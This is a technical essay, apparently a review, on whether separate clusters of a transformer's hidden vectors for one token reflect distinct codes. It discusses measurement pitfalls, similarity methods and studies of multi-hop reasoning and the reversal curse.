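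Massive activations can also distort standardisation. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token of every 128-token passage and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 elsewhere. Over all tokens, its standard deviation is about 88. Dividing by 88 removes nearly all of the coordinate's variation among ordinary tokens, including any split it contained. The sample used to compute μ and σ should therefore exclude first tokens.

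### Token frequency

In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that BERT's vectors for common words are less alike across contexts than people's judgements of meaning would suggest. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, each labelled for whether the word means the same thing in both. Among pairs with the same meaning, cosine similarity was lower for words that appeared more often in BERT's training data. The effect remained after they controlled for the word's number of senses, its part of speech and whether it had the same form in both sentences.

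The errors were large for the most common words. People judged that 54% of the pairs in the highest frequency group had the same meaning, but only 25% of those pairs counted as the same at a similarity threshold of 0.8, which worked best overall.

More frequent words also tend to have more widely spread vectors. Zhou and colleagues took ten vectors for each of 39,621 words and computed the radius of the smallest sphere containing each word's vectors. This radius had a correlation of 0.62 with log frequency. In a smaller set of words, frequency and number of senses together explained 58% of the variance in the radius, compared with 48% for frequency alone.

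A word's frequency is the same in every context, so it cannot divide the vectors of one word into groups. It can still mislead a researcher who applies one similarity threshold to every word and counts any pair of vectors below it as different codes. A simple correction for frequency may not help much. When Zhou and colleagues used cosine similarity to predict human ratings on a second dataset, adding frequency to the model raised the variance explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

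### Late layers and the next token

In a causal model, a hidden vector starts as a representation of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looked for the depth at which this change happens. At every layer, they checked whether the five vocabulary entries that best matched each hidden vector included the current token or the next one. They also measured the cosine similarity of each vector to both tokens' embeddings. In Gemma-2-2B, the change came at around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar change at different depths.

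The change happens at different layers for different tokens. In a passage about musical chords, the vector at "musical" still matched "musical" at layer 20 and matched "instrument" from layer 21. The vector at "into" had stopped matching "into" by layer 7. If two occurrences of the same token can also differ in this way, a researcher looking at a middle layer might find one group of vectors that still represents the token and another that already represents the prediction. The network would be processing both groups the same way, but at different speeds.

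By the last layers, the vectors for "bank" may form groups based on which word is likely to come next, such as "account" or "of". The vectors for an unambiguous word followed by the same two continuations might group in the same way.

### Clusters in untrained networks

Some clustering comes from the transformer's design and requires no learning. Attention tends to pull vectors together because it mixes each one with others. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that in a simplified transformer whose learned matrices all leave vectors unchanged, the tokens of an input first form clusters and eventually collapse to a single point.

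A series of blog posts tests this theory on real networks. The first, *Part 1*, measures the share of token pairs within a prompt with similarity above 0.9. In GPT-2 Large, this share levelled off at about 0.75 with random weights but stayed below about 0.16 in the trained network. In ALBERT, a relative of BERT that applies the same layer repeatedly, the share reached 1 by about the third layer with random weights. Training therefore seems to keep the architecture from drawing vectors together, though the vectors in trained GPT-2 Small and Medium also clustered heavily.

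The post also describes how a collapse can cause clustering algorithms to give false results. When all the vectors are nearly identical, rounding errors determine which are nearest neighbours, and some algorithms still find several clusters. The researchers therefore discarded some of their measurements wherever the vectors effectively occupied fewer than two dimensions.

These experiments compare different tokens in one prompt, so they do not show how often a single token's vectors split into groups in an untrained network. Such splits are plausible, though, because random attention still mixes in the neighbouring words. "Bank" after "river" and "bank" after "savings" will have different vectors even before training. If each neighbour occurs in half of the contexts, the vectors may form two groups. Finding these groups in a trained network is then no evidence that training produced them.

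The control is to run the same contexts through the same architecture with random weights and repeat the whole analysis. Rozner and Shain did this in their study of word senses, and the untrained models scored close to chance. A score that allows for the overall spread, such as the silhouette for the same division of the contexts, gives a better comparison between the trained and untrained networks than raw similarity does. Raw similarities are not comparable because they may all be near 1 in an untrained network.

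### Checks for a reported split

The following checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. Look at the length of every vector, which cosine similarity ignores. If one group's vectors are hundreds of times longer, the group probably consists of first tokens or others with massive activations. Starting every input with the same few words keeps the symbol out of first position.
2. Divide the gap between within-group and between-group similarity into contributions from each coordinate. The contributions add up to the gap, so it is easy to see whether one to three coordinates supply most of it. If they do, delete them and measure again.
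3. Repeat the analysis after standardisation, with the mean and standard deviation taken from many other tokens in similar text, and again with rank correlation in place of cosine similarity. A split that appears only after standardisation may still be real, as the example with the shared first coordinate shows, but it needs support from another method.
4. Try to predict each context's group from position, sentence order, punctuation and length alone. If this works well, balance the contexts and collect the vectors again.
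5. Record the network's most likely next token in each context. Compare contexts that differ in the symbol's meaning but have the same likely continuation, and prefer layers before the change from current to next token.
6. Put an unambiguous word of similar frequency into contexts that differ in the same ways. If its vectors split along the same direction, the difference probably belongs to the contexts.
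7. Repeat the analysis on several copies of the network with different random weights. For a small network trained from scratch, include the weights it had before training. The split should be clearly stronger in the trained network than in any of the copies.

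## The view that distant vectors can share one code

Even when a cluster split is real, the network may have only one code for the symbol. Later layers multiply each vector for "bank" by their own weights rather than comparing the vectors with each other, so they can respond to whatever the vectors have in common. Distant vectors can still share a code if the context shifts every token by the same amount. They may also share one if the context moves a whole set of symbols into new directions without changing the relations between them, though this is more disputed.

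### A shift that every token shares

Suppose a hidden vector is the sum of a token part and a context part. The token part for "bank" is (1, 0, 0), and two contexts add (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The resulting vectors, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Subtracting the context part from each vector leaves (1, 0, 0) both times, so the similarity becomes 1. A later layer could detect the token part without this subtraction, because the dot product of either vector with (1, 0, 0) is 1. Subtracting a single average over all tokens, as one might to reduce anisotropy, would not make the two vectors equal, because their context parts differ.

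Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, used averages to separate such shifts in trained networks:

h = μ + pos + ctx + resid

Here μ is the average of all hidden vectors at a layer, pos is the average shift at a given position, ctx is the average shift of all tokens in a given passage, and resid is the remainder. In GPT-2, the ctx shifts of two passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 within a topic cluster and 0.10 between clusters, so a passage's topic shifts its tokens' vectors in a partly predictable direction. The formula has no term for the token itself, so resid contains both the token's own code and any response to context peculiar to that token.

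Languages are an extreme case. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) starts from the hypothesis that a sentence's vector in multilingual BERT is the sum of a part for its language and a part for its meaning, and removes the language part by subtracting the language's average vector. *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (2020) also adds the average for another language, so that the network should treat the vector for English "me" as the one for its Chinese equivalent. If this works for most words, a shift that marks the language separates the English vectors from the Chinese ones, and the network may need only one code for each meaning.

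### Testing for a shared shift

To make the earlier check with an unambiguous word more exact, a researcher can subtract the centroid of one "bank" group from the centroid of the other, then do the same for tokens such as "Tuesday", which means the same thing in financial and riverside sentences. If the vectors for "Tuesday" differ in the same direction and by about the same amount as those for "bank", the split reflects the context. A difference found only in "bank" would be much better evidence for a second code.

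As with centring and standardisation, the estimate has to come from other tokens, because subtracting each "bank" group's own mean would remove a shared shift but also hide a real second code.

Sampling noise makes the shifts of different tokens look less similar than they are. In the earlier example, the vectors have 768 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. If one kind of context adds 8 to the first coordinate of every token, and each token is sampled in 50 contexts of each kind, the measured differences for two tokens would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.68, although the true shifts are identical. A researcher can find the highest cosine similarity to realistically expect by measuring the same token's difference twice, on separate sets of contexts.

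In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) came close to running this test on about 1,000 English words. They put each word in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept:", then the word) and in five others, such as one about the feelings the word evokes. They measured how far, and in what direction, each of the five moved the word's vector from its position in the neutral sentence.

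In four models, the typical angle between one word's movement and the average direction was 38 to 50 degrees. The angle would be about 90 degrees if the movements were unrelated and 0 if they were all parallel. If words deviate from the average independently of each other, the movements of two words have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so the shift is partly shared across words and partly specific to each word. Hu and colleagues emphasise the specific part and conclude that no single direction dominates, because the leading component explains only 7% to 15% of the variance. But that variance is measured around the average movement, so it excludes the part that all words share.

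The part specific to each word also has some structure. Concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones, and knowing which words moved alike in one model helped to predict how other words moved in a different model. It is therefore fairest to compare "bank" with similar nouns, because "shop" and "bridge" might share a shift that "Tuesday" lacks.

### Symbols that move together

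A shared shift cannot explain every case in which a context changes the vectors of many symbols. Suppose three symbols have these vectors in two contexts:

| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| **p** | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| **q** | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| **r** | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

Each symbol's vectors in the two contexts have a cosine similarity of 0. The shift test finds no common shift for p and q, because their differences between contexts, (1, 0, -1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, -1), are at right angles. But the relations between the symbols are the same in both contexts, with p and q at right angles and r halfway between them. In context B, the whole set is rotated into a different subspace.

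Researchers can look for such a pattern in several ways, all of which compare a set of symbols rather than the vectors of one symbol. One of them, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. As *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes it, the researcher measures the distance between every pair of items in one system, does the same in another, and correlates the two lists of distances. This is useful for comparing a brain region with a computer model because the researcher doesn't have to match neurons to coordinates. Within one network, the coordinates already correspond, so a researcher who uses this method discards that information.

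Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection R, scaling s and shift t that bring one set of vectors, X, as close as possible to another, Y:

M² = min ‖sXR + t − Y‖²

The remainder, M², is called the disparity. For the three symbols it is 0, because swapping the first two coordinates with the last two makes the sets identical.

The principal components of the vectors in context A are the directions along which those vectors vary most. Subspace overlap is the share of the variance in context B that lies along the top *k* of these components. For the three symbols, the overlap is 0 because the vectors in B do not vary in the first two coordinates.

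Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of the coordinates in each of two contexts so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the symbols. It then finds further pairs of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and researchers usually report the average correlation across pairs. A common version, SVCCA, first reduces each set of vectors to its top principal components.

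Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, classify such measures by the differences they ignore:

| Method | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | Distances between symbols within each context | Orientation and overall scale; also location, if it uses straight-line distance |
| Procrustes alignment | Positions after the best rotation, scaling and shift | Location, orientation and overall scale |
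| Subspace overlap | Directions in which the vectors vary | Location, and which vector belongs to which symbol |
| Canonical correlation | Weighted sums that rise and fall together | Location, orientation and uneven stretching |

Only subspace overlap can distinguish a rotation from a shared shift. A shared shift leaves the directions of variation unchanged, so the overlap stays high, while a rotation into new directions lowers it. The other methods can give a perfect score in both cases.

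### Numbers in different tasks

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, applied most of these methods to the numbers 1 to 9, written as digits and as words. They wrote five sentences for each of several tasks. Some sentences used a number as a quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"). Others compared two numbers, added or multiplied them, named the number before or after another, or gave an example of an odd, even or prime number. The models were BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, a version trained further on mathematics. Most analyses used vectors from three quarters of the way through the layers.

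In two-dimensional plots, the vectors clustered by task. The separation was finer in Qwen2.5-Math than in BERT, where the comparison, ordering and arithmetic tasks overlapped considerably. Digits and number words also lay in different regions. Someone counting clusters would conclude that these models have several codes for 3.

Within each task, however, the cosine similarity between two numbers' vectors fell steadily as the difference between the numbers grew, in both BERT and Qwen2.5-Math. When Hu and colleagues aligned the tasks with each other, the average Procrustes disparity was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 after they shuffled which vector belonged to which number. They left the odd-or-even and prime tasks out of this part of the study because the vectors in those tasks were arranged differently.

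In Qwen2.5-Math, the overlap between the subspaces of two tasks was mostly below 0.2. The highest values, 0.36 to 0.42, were for naming the number before and the number after. Yet the average canonical correlations were typically 0.80 to 0.90, but lower for the odd-or-even and prime tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model puts the tasks in separate subspaces, which reduces interference between them, but keeps the same relations between numbers in each. On this account, multiplying one task's vectors by a fixed matrix can largely convert them into another's.

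### Whether nine numbers and five sentences are enough

A flexible alignment can closely match two small sets of vectors even if they have little in common. Nine vectors vary in at most eight directions around their mean, and in a space as large as BERT's, a rotation can carry those eight directions onto any other eight. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) show in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* that when there are many dimensions and few points, the best rotation partly fits noise, which makes two sets of vectors look more alike than they are.

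The shuffled comparison largely resolves this worry for the Procrustes result, because the shuffled sets had just as much freedom to rotate and their disparity was still about 8 to 27 times higher. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) recommend the same kind of comparison for any similarity score, because the score expected by chance is often well above zero and rises with the ratio of coordinates to inputs. Nine numbers are enough to show that the tasks arrange them in a similar order.

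It is less clear that the network creates this similarity as it performs the tasks. Every task starts from the same table entry for "3", and earlier work that Hu and colleagues cite found that those entries already have the number-line pattern. Some of the sentences also supply information about order. In "The number after two is three", the vector at "three" can take in information from "two", and in "The number after three is four", the vector at "four" can take in information from "three". Neighbouring numbers therefore have similar contexts.

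The canonical correlations are much weaker evidence, and Hu and colleagues report no chance level for them. With one vector per number and more than eight coordinates, the method returns eight correlations of exactly 1 for almost any two sets of nine vectors, including random ones. A similar problem arose in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, which correlated brain connections with symptoms using about 1.3 people per variable. The top two correlations were 0.99 and 0.98, but both fell to about 0 in people left out of the fitting.

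The number study used the individual vectors here, which gives 45 per task if each of the five sentences appears with each number. It also reduced them to their main components. Both steps reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose a network gave every number an arbitrary vector in one task and an unrelated one in another, and each sentence added its own shift. The 45 vectors for a task would then vary in only 12 dimensions, eight for the numbers and four for the sentences. If the researcher paired the vectors by number and sentence, all 12 canonical correlations would normally be 1. A high correlation may therefore mean only that the network distinguishes the nine numbers in both tasks, not that it arranges them alike.

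Low overlap may come from the wording of the sentences. Suppose the numbers vary along the same directions in two tasks but account for only 20% of the variance in each, while the wording of the five sentences accounts for the other 80%, along directions specific to each task. The overlap would be about 0.2, even though the network has not rotated the numbers. Averaging over the sentences before computing the overlap would reduce this effect. Repeating the Procrustes alignment with a shift but no rotation would also help. If the disparity stayed near 0.010, a shared shift would be enough to explain the result.

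A stronger test would use more numbers, perhaps 1 to 100, and many more sentences, so that the researcher could fit the map on some of the numbers and check it on the rest. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) similarly scores all its fitted measures on held-out data. The number study gives good evidence that the order of the numbers stays the same when the task changes, but only weak evidence that the network has rotated one code into several subspaces.

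### Whether the network has the map

Even if larger studies confirm the rotation, those who count each cluster as a separate code can reply that a shared structure helps the network only if the network applies the map between the subspaces. In the example with three symbols, a later layer might detect p in context A by taking the dot product with (1, 0, 0, 0). The result is 1 in context A and 0 in context B, so whatever the network has learned to do with p in context A will not happen in context B. A researcher can find the rotation that would fix this, but the network itself may not apply it.

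If a shared shift is at right angles to the token part, a layer that reads the token part gets the same result in every context, so it needs no map, unlike with a rotation.

Comparisons between separate models strengthen the reply. In their study of 1,000 words and related experiments, Hu and colleagues also compared how different models arrange the same words, using a measure based on the similarities between words within each model. The score was above 0.7 out of 1 at most depths for most pairs of models. Llama and Gemma never exchange vectors, so they cannot be using one code in the sense that matters here. They probably arrange words alike because they learned from similar text. Two subspaces within one network could have the same arrangement for the same reason, even if the network learned each separately.

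In monkey motor cortex, two subspaces do seem to be linked. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded neurons in two monkeys as they prepared to reach for a target and then reached. The activity during preparation and during movement lay in almost completely separate subspaces, which overlapped less than random directions within the recorded activity would. Even so, a linear map from the preparatory activity predicted the later movement activity very well (R² of 0.95 and 0.97), including for reaches not used to fit the map. Just before the movement began, activity left the preparatory subspace and appeared in the movement subspace.

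Elsayed and colleagues note that information can pass between such subspaces "provided the appropriate dynamics are present". In the monkeys, preparation leads to movement, so the researchers could observe the transfer. A sentence about 3 apples and a sentence about 1 times 3 are separate inputs to a language model, and neither leads to the other. For the model to use one code for both, its layers would have to convert the two vectors into a common form or read both with the same weights. The number study did not test whether the model does either.

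## Whether split codes explain failures to generalise

If a network has two codes for a symbol and cannot convert one into the other, what it learned under one code should be unavailable when it uses the other. This is hard to test in a large language model, because researchers rarely know which combinations of facts the model saw in training. Ye and colleagues therefore invented all the facts and tracked a small network throughout its training.

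### Invented facts and two-step questions

The invented world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each a single token with no meaning. Every entity has 20 facts, each linking it through one relation to a randomly chosen entity, for a total of 40,000 facts of the form "*Emma*, author, Austen". A two-step question chains two facts, so "*Emma*, author, birthplace" has the answer Steventon, with Austen as the unstated bridge entity.

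Ye and colleagues randomly labelled 95% of the facts in-distribution (ID) and the other 5% out-of-distribution (OOD). Every fact appears alone in the training data, but only ID facts also appear as steps in the roughly 274,000 two-step training questions.

Each test question combines two facts in a new way, and either fact may be ID or OOD. The network uses the GPT-2 architecture, with 8 layers and 768-dimensional vectors. The researchers trained it from scratch for up to three weeks, continuing long after it had memorised the training data.

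A network can derive its vector for a bridge entity from an ID fact or an OOD fact. For example, it might derive one vector for Austen from the ID fact "*Emma*, author, Austen" and another from the OOD fact "*Persuasion*, author, Austen". Austen's birthplace is the same either way, so the network ought to treat the two vectors alike.

### ID cohesion and OOD alignment

For a bridge entity *b*, let I be the set of its ID-derived vectors, O the set of its OOD-derived vectors and *c* the centroid of I. The two scores are

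ID cohesion(b) = (1/|I|) × Σ cos(h, c), summed over the vectors h in I

OOD alignment(b) = (1/|O|) × Σ cos(h, c), summed over the vectors h in O

Ye and colleagues average each score over all bridge entities. Suppose the ID-derived vectors for Austen are (3, 1) and (3, -1), and the only OOD-derived one is (1, 3). The centroid of the ID-derived vectors is (3, 0), so cohesion is 0.95 and alignment is 0.32.

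On average, 19 ID facts and one OOD fact lead to each entity. With that many ID vectors, scoring them against their own centroid inflates cohesion very little. If every pair of vectors had a similarity of 0.8, cohesion would be 0.90 and alignment 0.89. The scarcity of OOD facts matters more, because about 37% of entities should have none leading to them and many others only one. Alignment is therefore a reasonable average for the network but very noisy for any single entity.

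Neither score subtracts the similarity between vectors for different entities. If all the network's vectors became more alike during training, both scores would rise without any change in how the network represents Austen in particular.

### Three phases of training

The network first memorised its training data and failed on nearly all new two-step questions. At this stage, the ID-derived and OOD-derived vectors were both scattered in a plot of one randomly chosen bridge entity. Ye and colleagues could still usually decode the entity's name from such vectors, so the scatter did not mean the information was missing.

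In the second phase, the network learned to answer new combinations of ID facts, and ID cohesion rose. The plot now showed a tight cluster of ID-derived vectors with the OOD-derived ones outside it. The network still failed when the first step was an OOD fact. The separate-codes view predicts this pattern, in which one entity has two groups of vectors and the network's skill works for only one of them.

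Much later, the OOD-derived vectors moved into the ID cluster. As OOD alignment rose, so did accuracy on questions with an OOD first step and an ID second step. The network kept failing questions with an OOD second step until the end of training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment with the same numbers of entities, relations and layers, and found the same sequence.

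The timing partly makes up for the missing baseline. A general drift towards similarity would probably have raised both scores together, but alignment began to rise well after cohesion.

### Why the two groups merge

Nothing in training directly rewards the network for putting OOD-derived vectors in the ID cluster, because OOD facts never appear in two-step questions. Ye and colleagues explain the merger through causal masking. The vector at "author" is the same whether the input stops there or continues with "birthplace", so the single fact and the two-step question share it. For the single fact, this vector has to lead to the output "Austen", and so does the vector for every other fact with that answer, ID or OOD. This shared requirement gradually draws the vectors together.

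Results from several changes to the training data support this account. When the researchers removed the single ID facts but kept the two-step questions and the OOD facts, accuracy on questions with an OOD first step stayed near chance. When they removed only some of the single ID facts, the network began to supply the missing ones at the same time as it began to answer new ID combinations. A network trained on two-step questions alone still learned to combine ID facts, but took much longer.

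Ye and colleagues also did three runs in which ID facts made up 80%, 50% and 30% of the total, with OOD facts making up the rest. Only the 80% run reached the last phase, as the original 95% run had. In the other two, the network learned to combine ID facts, but OOD alignment and accuracy on OOD first steps both stayed low. The researchers conclude that ID facts have to dominate. But they fixed the total number of facts and the number of training questions per ID fact, so runs with a lower proportion of ID facts also had fewer training questions. At 7.2 questions per ID fact, the three runs would have had about 230,000, 144,000 and 86,000. The failures may be due to the lower proportion of ID facts, the smaller number of training questions, or both.

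### Is clustering necessary, and is it enough?

Ye and colleagues conclude that clustering is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient, and their design strongly supports the second claim. If Austen's place of death is an OOD fact, the network can answer "*Emma*, author, birthplace" but not "*Emma*, author, deathplace". The vector at "author" is identical in both questions, so every measure of clustering there gives the same result for both.

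They argue the point differently, using runs in which cohesion and accuracy did not change together. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on new ID combinations did not closely follow cohesion. They also say that in an experiment with three-step questions, cohesion levelled off early while accuracy rose gradually. In their appendix, however, they describe the two as rising together, so the larger model is the better example.

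It is harder to show that alignment is necessary for generalisation. In these runs, the network never succeeded on OOD first steps while alignment stayed low, but a handful of runs on one kind of task can't rule out a network that would. Later layers might use only a few directions of a vector, so two vectors could work equally well despite a low cosine similarity.

A correlation over training is weak evidence by itself, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The evidence here is stronger because alignment and accuracy also both stayed low in the runs with fewer ID facts, and in the larger model they rose and fell together late in training. Accuracy on OOD first steps also can't have caused the alignment, because those questions were not in the training data and so could not affect the weights.

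A common cause is still possible. The training procedure's penalty on large weights, for example, might favour tidier vectors and, separately, better use of them. One test would be to check, at a single point in the third phase, whether the network answers correctly for the bridge entities whose OOD vectors have already joined the cluster and fails for the rest. Averages over all entities cannot show this. Replacing one vector with another is a more direct test, and Zhang and colleagues found that such swaps preserved the answer more often as the network generalised better.

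### Why the second step fails

The failure with out-of-distribution second steps may involve a different kind of split, in which the network has one code for Austen when it reads her name and another when it infers her.

Ye and colleagues showed how specific the failure is by excluding some ID facts from the second step of training questions. The network could use these facts alone and as first steps, but consistently failed when a test question needed one as a second step. Partway through the second phase, accuracy was higher for facts that had appeared more often as second steps.

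Zhang and colleagues explain this by what the upper layers learn. When the network reads "Austen, birthplace", the lower layers retrieve Steventon by about layer 5, and the upper layers only pass it to the output. In "*Emma*, author, birthplace", the lower layers retrieve Austen, and the upper layers have to look up her birthplace. The upper layers are trained to do this lookup only on facts that occur as second steps in training. As evidence, the researchers found that a linear map could predict the final vector from the layer-5 vector almost perfectly for single facts, but noticeably less well for two-step questions.

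In the standard network, they also measured an average cosine similarity of -0.003 between the layer-5 vector for an inferred bridge entity and the layer-1 vector for the same entity as an input token. This does not by itself show that the network has two unrelated codes for the entity, because the vectors come from different layers, and even the second relation's vector had a similarity of only 0.31 between layers 1 and 5. The result also depends on which layers are compared. The layer-4 vector for the inferred entity had a similarity of 0.35 to the entity's entry in the embedding table.

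Zhang and colleagues then trained a looped network, in which layers 5 to 8 reuse the weights of layers 1 to 4. The similarity between the inferred entity and the input token rose from -0.003 to 0.81. Accuracy rose to 97% on questions with only the second step OOD and to 84% on questions with both steps OOD. With a Llama-style network or with facts in natural language, accuracy was 74% to 83% on the first kind of question and 54% to 66% on the second.

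The looped network fits the idea that a fact learned under one code is unavailable under another, but it changes two things at once. It makes the codes alike, and it gives the network a second pass through the layers that store the facts. In a standard network, Austen's vector is ready only at layer 5, after the lower layers that store her birthplace. Matching codes would not help if the fact were stored only in those lower layers. Training the upper layers on OOD facts given as hidden vectors, without the loop, also improved accuracy. This shows that the upper layers lacked the facts in a usable form, which both the mismatched codes and the missing second pass would predict.

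### Changing the format of the facts

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, fixed the second-step failure in a standard network without a loop. They added a second copy of each single fact with a placeholder token in front, as in "placeholder, Austen, birthplace". This moves "Austen" to the second position, where a two-step question has "author" and the network forms its vector for the inferred Austen, and "birthplace" to the third position, as in the two-step question.

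With 200 entities and 20 relations, accuracy on questions with two OOD steps rose from near zero to perfect. The network needed the new format for both ID and OOD facts. If only the OOD facts had it, the network failed, even though it had seen every OOD fact in the right position. If only some OOD facts had it, the network partly succeeded. Without two-step training questions, the network could not combine even ID facts.

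A shared code would explain why the ID facts matter. They appear both in the new format and in two-step questions, so training on them might teach the network to treat the name "Austen" in second position like the inferred Austen. This could then help with OOD facts in the same format. Venuto and Venuto suggest a similar explanation, but they measured only accuracy, so it remains a hypothesis.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, also measured only accuracy. They wrote English biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and asked two-step questions such as when someone's friend was born. They tried nine ways of adding material to the training text, eight of which combined facts for some of the people. For those people, accuracy on questions not used in fine-tuning reached 76%. For everyone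 else, it was 1% or 2% in all nine conditions.

In some conditions, the network had also partly forgotten the single facts about the second group. This could explain some of the failures but not all of them, because in one condition a Llama-style network correctly answered 99% of single-fact questions about these people and only 1% of two-step ones. The result is consistent with the merger that Ye and colleagues found. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so both steps of every question about the second group used facts that the network had never combined. Ye and colleagues' network also failed on such questions.

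### Identity bridges

Another approach is to directly connect an entity's two roles, as output and as input. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* starts from training data with single facts and no two-step questions. The network learns to output "Austen" after "*Emma*, author" and "Steventon" after "Austen, birthplace", but nothing in the data requires it to connect the Austen it outputs with the Austen it receives as input. For each such entity, the researchers added an identity bridge, which is a training example with the entity as both the input and the correct output.

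Networks trained this way answered nearly all two-step questions correctly when there was one type of first relation, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of types rose to nine. When Venuto and Venuto adapted the method to their own data, which had 20 relations that could occur in either step, accuracy was zero.

A very simple model helps to explain both the success and the decline. It gives each input token a row of scores, one for every possible output, and adds up the rows:

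scores = (sum of the input tokens' vectors) × output matrix

The row for "Austen" has to favour both "Austen", because of the identity bridge, and "Steventon", because of the birthplace fact. The row for "*Emma*" only has to favour "Austen". Training tends towards solutions in which rows share structure, so the row for "*Emma*" comes to resemble the one for "Austen" and also favours "Steventon". The relations mainly determine whether the output is a person or a place. The model then answers the two-step question, but it would also answer "Steventon" if someone asked where *Emma* was born.

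The paper calls this a shortcut and finds signs of it in pretrained language models. After the models were fine-tuned on single facts, the author's birthplace became a more likely answer when a prompt named a novel and asked for a city of birth without mentioning the author. The shortcut also explains why more relations cause trouble. If *Emma* has an author, a publisher and an illustrator, its row cannot closely match all three of their rows.

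Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights restored much of the accuracy on the harder data. In two-dimensional plots, the vectors for "*Emma*, author" then moved towards the vector for "Austen", unlike in the standard network. The evidence for this alignment is mainly plots and vector-transplant tests. There are no cosine scores to compare with Ye and colleagues'.

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) measured cosine similarity in *Feature Resemblance*. They proved that in a simplified one-layer transformer trained in stages, the vectors for *Emma* and Austen become almost parallel with identity bridges and stay almost at right angles without them. They also proved that this network answers two-step questions only with the bridges. In a GPT-2 network, the similarity was 0.96 and the success rate 99.7% with identity bridges, compared with 0.02 and 0% without them.

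These figures compare two different symbols, so they do not measure whether Austen has one code or two. The test questions also leave out the first relation, as in "*Emma*, birthplace", and the network succeeds by treating the novel as if it were its author. High similarity between the two helps on this test, but a network that had to distinguish books from people would need their vectors to differ.

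Xu and colleagues also studied analogies, which make it possible to compare similarity and success across several models. The network learns that chairs and sofas are both for resting and that a sofa is furniture, and then has to classify a chair. It does well if it learns the shared use first and the category afterwards, but much worse if it learns the category before the sofa's use.

| Network | All together | Category last | Shared use last |
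|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, from scratch | 0.995 (100%) | 0.80 (100%) | 0.43 (0.7%) |
| Llama-3-1B | 0.82 (73%) | 0.80 (86%) | 0.64 (53%) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.85 (85%) | 0.80 (72%) | 0.75 (33%) |
| Qwen-3-8B, selected activations | 0.38 (84%) | 0.38 (75%) | 0.27 (34%) |

Each cell gives the cosine similarity between the two entities, with the success rate in brackets. Within every network, the training order with the lowest similarity also had the lowest success rate. The numbers are not comparable across networks, since a similarity of 0.75 went with 33% success in one model and 0.64 with 53% in another. The Qwen-3-8B row needs particular caution, because similarities between its complete vectors separated the training orders less clearly, and the researchers then switched to the strongest 20% of activations in part of the network.

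### The reversal curse

A network that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often cannot answer "Who is Mary Stone's husband?", a failure known as the reversal curse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that one cause is a split between two codes for the same person. The network forms one vector for Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name as the subject of a sentence, and another in its upper layers when it predicts her name as the object. If it doesn't connect the two, it stores the marriage as a fact about Tom that it can't use when asked about Mary.

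Their other proposed cause is interference between different people. Suppose two names activate hidden units with strengths α and β, and these units produce the vectors *a* and *b*. In a simplified layer, one training step of size η changes *a* by

Δa = -η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a - η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the training loss. The first term is the change that *a* needs. The second comes from *b*, and it grows with the overlap between the two activation patterns. Two people with similar names may therefore disturb each other's vectors during training.

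Wang and Sun began by removing both problems. They gave every entity its own learnable vector, with no name to decode, and trained standard transformers on facts for six pairs of opposite relations. Some facts appeared in both directions, so that the network could learn the rule, and others in only one direction, with the reverse kept for testing. The networks had to rank the correct entity above all others, scoring 1 if they always put it first and 0.5 if they always put it second. Networks with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98. These are the best test scores at any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic, but they show that a standard transformer can learn reversal.

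The researchers then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%, regardless of the network's depth.

Wang and Sun tried to restore a consistent code by changing what the network predicts. The first layers turn each name into a vector, and later layers predict the missing entity's vector instead of its name. Training rewards a prediction for being closer to the vector the first layers give the correct entity than to the vectors they give other entities. A person's vectors as subject and as object therefore have to be compatible. The ranking score recovered to 0.86 in the shallowest network but fell to 0.23 in the deepest, and Wang and Sun attribute the drop to interference building up over the layers. Adding a layer that keeps similar names apart raised the scores considerably, but it did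 not help a standard network that still predicted names.

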